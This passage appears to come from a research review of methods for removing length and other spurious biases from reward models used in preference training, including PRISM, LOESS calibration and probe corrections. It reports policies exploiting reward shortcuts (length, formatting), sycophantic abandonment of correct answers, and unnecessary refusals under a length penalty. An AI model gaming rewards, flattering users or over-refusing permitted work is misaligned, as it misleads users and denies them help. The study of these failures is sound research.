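There was no clear effect on sycophancy, measured as how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after a user challenged it. The intervals were about six points on either side, so the test could have missed a small change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already too high to rise much, but that isn't very convincing, since a rate of 65% leaves plenty of room for an increase.

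A length penalty might affect other kinds of sycophancy more. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and prompts, so a length penalty could favour them. The training experiment measured only whether the policy gave up factual answers, so it didn't test this.

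The theory describes policies at the exact optimum, and these runs stopped far short of it. With the KL weight of 0.02 and the larger penalty, the exponential tilt would multiply a response's odds by $e^{400}$ if it were 100 tokens shorter and nothing else in its score changed. The experiment shows that substitution can occur in ordinary training, but it covers one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

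Lamparth and colleagues cite some similar, earlier evidence from Miao and others (2025), who trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive caution, with unnecessary refusals. But Miao's group didn't measure refusals without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

### Correlations that disappear across prompts

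A correction can also fail on the very feature it targets. As the section on PRISM's test results showed, a correlation of zero across prompts can hide a preference for length within each one. The following example of the same problem uses simpler numbers:

| Prompt | Length | Score | Score minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
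| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here too, the correlation across all four responses is zero, but the longer response scores one point higher on each prompt. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that starts by choosing each response half the time would end up choosing the longer one 88% of the time.

The covariance across all responses is the sum of a within-prompt part and a between-prompt part. Within each prompt, longer responses score higher, which contributes +0.25. Between prompts, B's responses are longer and score lower on average, which contributes −0.25. Only the within-prompt part affects the policy, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time.

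The same example shows how a network can avoid PRISM's decorrelation penalty by changing only the prompts' baseline scores. Suppose the scores on prompt B start at 0 and 1, as on prompt A. The squared correlation is then 0.2, and lowering both scores on B by half a point reduces it to zero. The penalty's slope is also zero at that point, so it doesn't push the network to change further.

Subtracting each prompt's averages before calculating the correlation would fix this. In the example, the correlation would become 1 and the penalty would reach its maximum. With preference pairs, this amounts to correlating the margin with the difference in length between the two responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of per-prompt adjustment for measuring how much a reward depends on any feature.

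A correction fitted to all the prompts together can also create a bias. Suppose both responses to prompt A score 0, and both responses to prompt B score −1 because B is harder. Length has no effect within either prompt, but B's responses are longer, so a line fitted to all four scores falls by 0.4 per unit of length. Subtracting that trend gives the longer response to each prompt an advantage of 0.4.

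Something similar may explain why the LOESS calibration nearly eliminated the correlation across prompts on AlpacaEval but not within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues give the results for each reward model, using best-of-N selection. The correlations below are within prompts. The length-adjusted win rate compares the responses selected after calibration with those selected before it.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate after (%) | GSM8K correlation, before → after |
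|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4 | 0.30 → 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7 | 0.03 → 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2 | −0.01 → 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2 | −0.02 → 0.07 |

For the four newer models, the calibration created a preference for longer solutions on GSM8K's maths problems, where there had been almost none, as one would expect if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. On AlpacaEval, the calibration made the same four models prefer shorter responses, which suggests that the trend across prompts was stronger than the trend within them.

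The selected responses got significantly worse for two models on AlpacaEval, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the Allen Institute's model. These declines reflect either overcorrection or harmful substitution, but Lamparth and colleagues can't tell which because they didn't measure other features of the selected responses.

Even the correlation within prompts does not reliably indicate quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest bias towards short responses on AlpacaEval, but its selections improved slightly. The probe correction brought the correlation for the Allen Institute's model close to zero, from −0.06 to −0.01, but this was the only model whose AlpacaEval selections the correction made worse.

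The comparison between the two methods isn't independent, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the probe. They also used the calibration's default strength instead of tuning it for each model. The calibration's developers had found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench, but it would probably have made these biases worse, since it subtracts more of the same trend. A weaker setting might have helped on both data sets.

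### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

A related question is whether a reward model that does better on a benchmark also produces a better policy. The most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues found is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of random error, optimised a policy against each one, and used the other reward models in turn to judge the results.

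Lamparth and colleagues report a rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, rising to 0.67 with a moderate KL penalty. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of very different quality. Testing more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Policy quality was also judged by reward models, so the evaluation would not have detected any shortcuts they shared with the model under test.

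*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more striking mismatch, which Lamparth and colleagues also describe. Four reward models were used to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, while one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. However, the four averages were only 1.2 points apart, each came from a single run, and the larger reward models used a weaker KL penalty. This is weak evidence that better benchmark scores lead to worse policies, but it suggests that a six-point gap on RewardBench may make little difference.

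A benchmark can also fail to show an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and others (2023) in which extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's preference accuracy by at most one point. But human raters found the resulting policy significantly more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

### What the published tests measure

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to certify success. In five, including the probe method that Lamparth and Fein had worked on, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although reward models tend to penalise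 hedging and a length penalty also discourages it.

Many of these corrections may still have worked. The survey shows that the evidence is missing, and most of the works were published before anyone proposed this standard.

PRISM's published evidence also falls short of the standard. PRISM targets several shortcuts together, which leaves fewer known features for the policy to exploit. But even if the reward no longer depends on any targeted feature in a fixed set of responses, the policy's responses may still show those features. The policy experiments measured only one targeted feature, length, so they don't show whether the policies became less flattering or more confident.

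If PRISM's policies are better than those trained with an ordinary reward, the method may have removed the shortcut, with or without side effects. It could also have replaced the shortcut with another, because the language model that judged the responses may itself favour confident or heavily formatted text.

The RM-Bench results suggest that PRISM may still reward formatting, which is one reason to suspect substitution. The preference for formatting may have replaced a preference for length, or it may have been there all along. Counting the headings and bullet points in responses from policies trained with PRISM and with an ordinary reward would help distinguish these explanations.

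Ye and colleagues could measure the other targeted features with little extra work, because they already have the tools. Rating 1,000 responses from each of two policies on three features would take 6,000 calls to GPT-4o, far fewer than the training data required. But they would also need a separate measure of sycophancy, because PRISM's training already uses GPT-4o's ratings.
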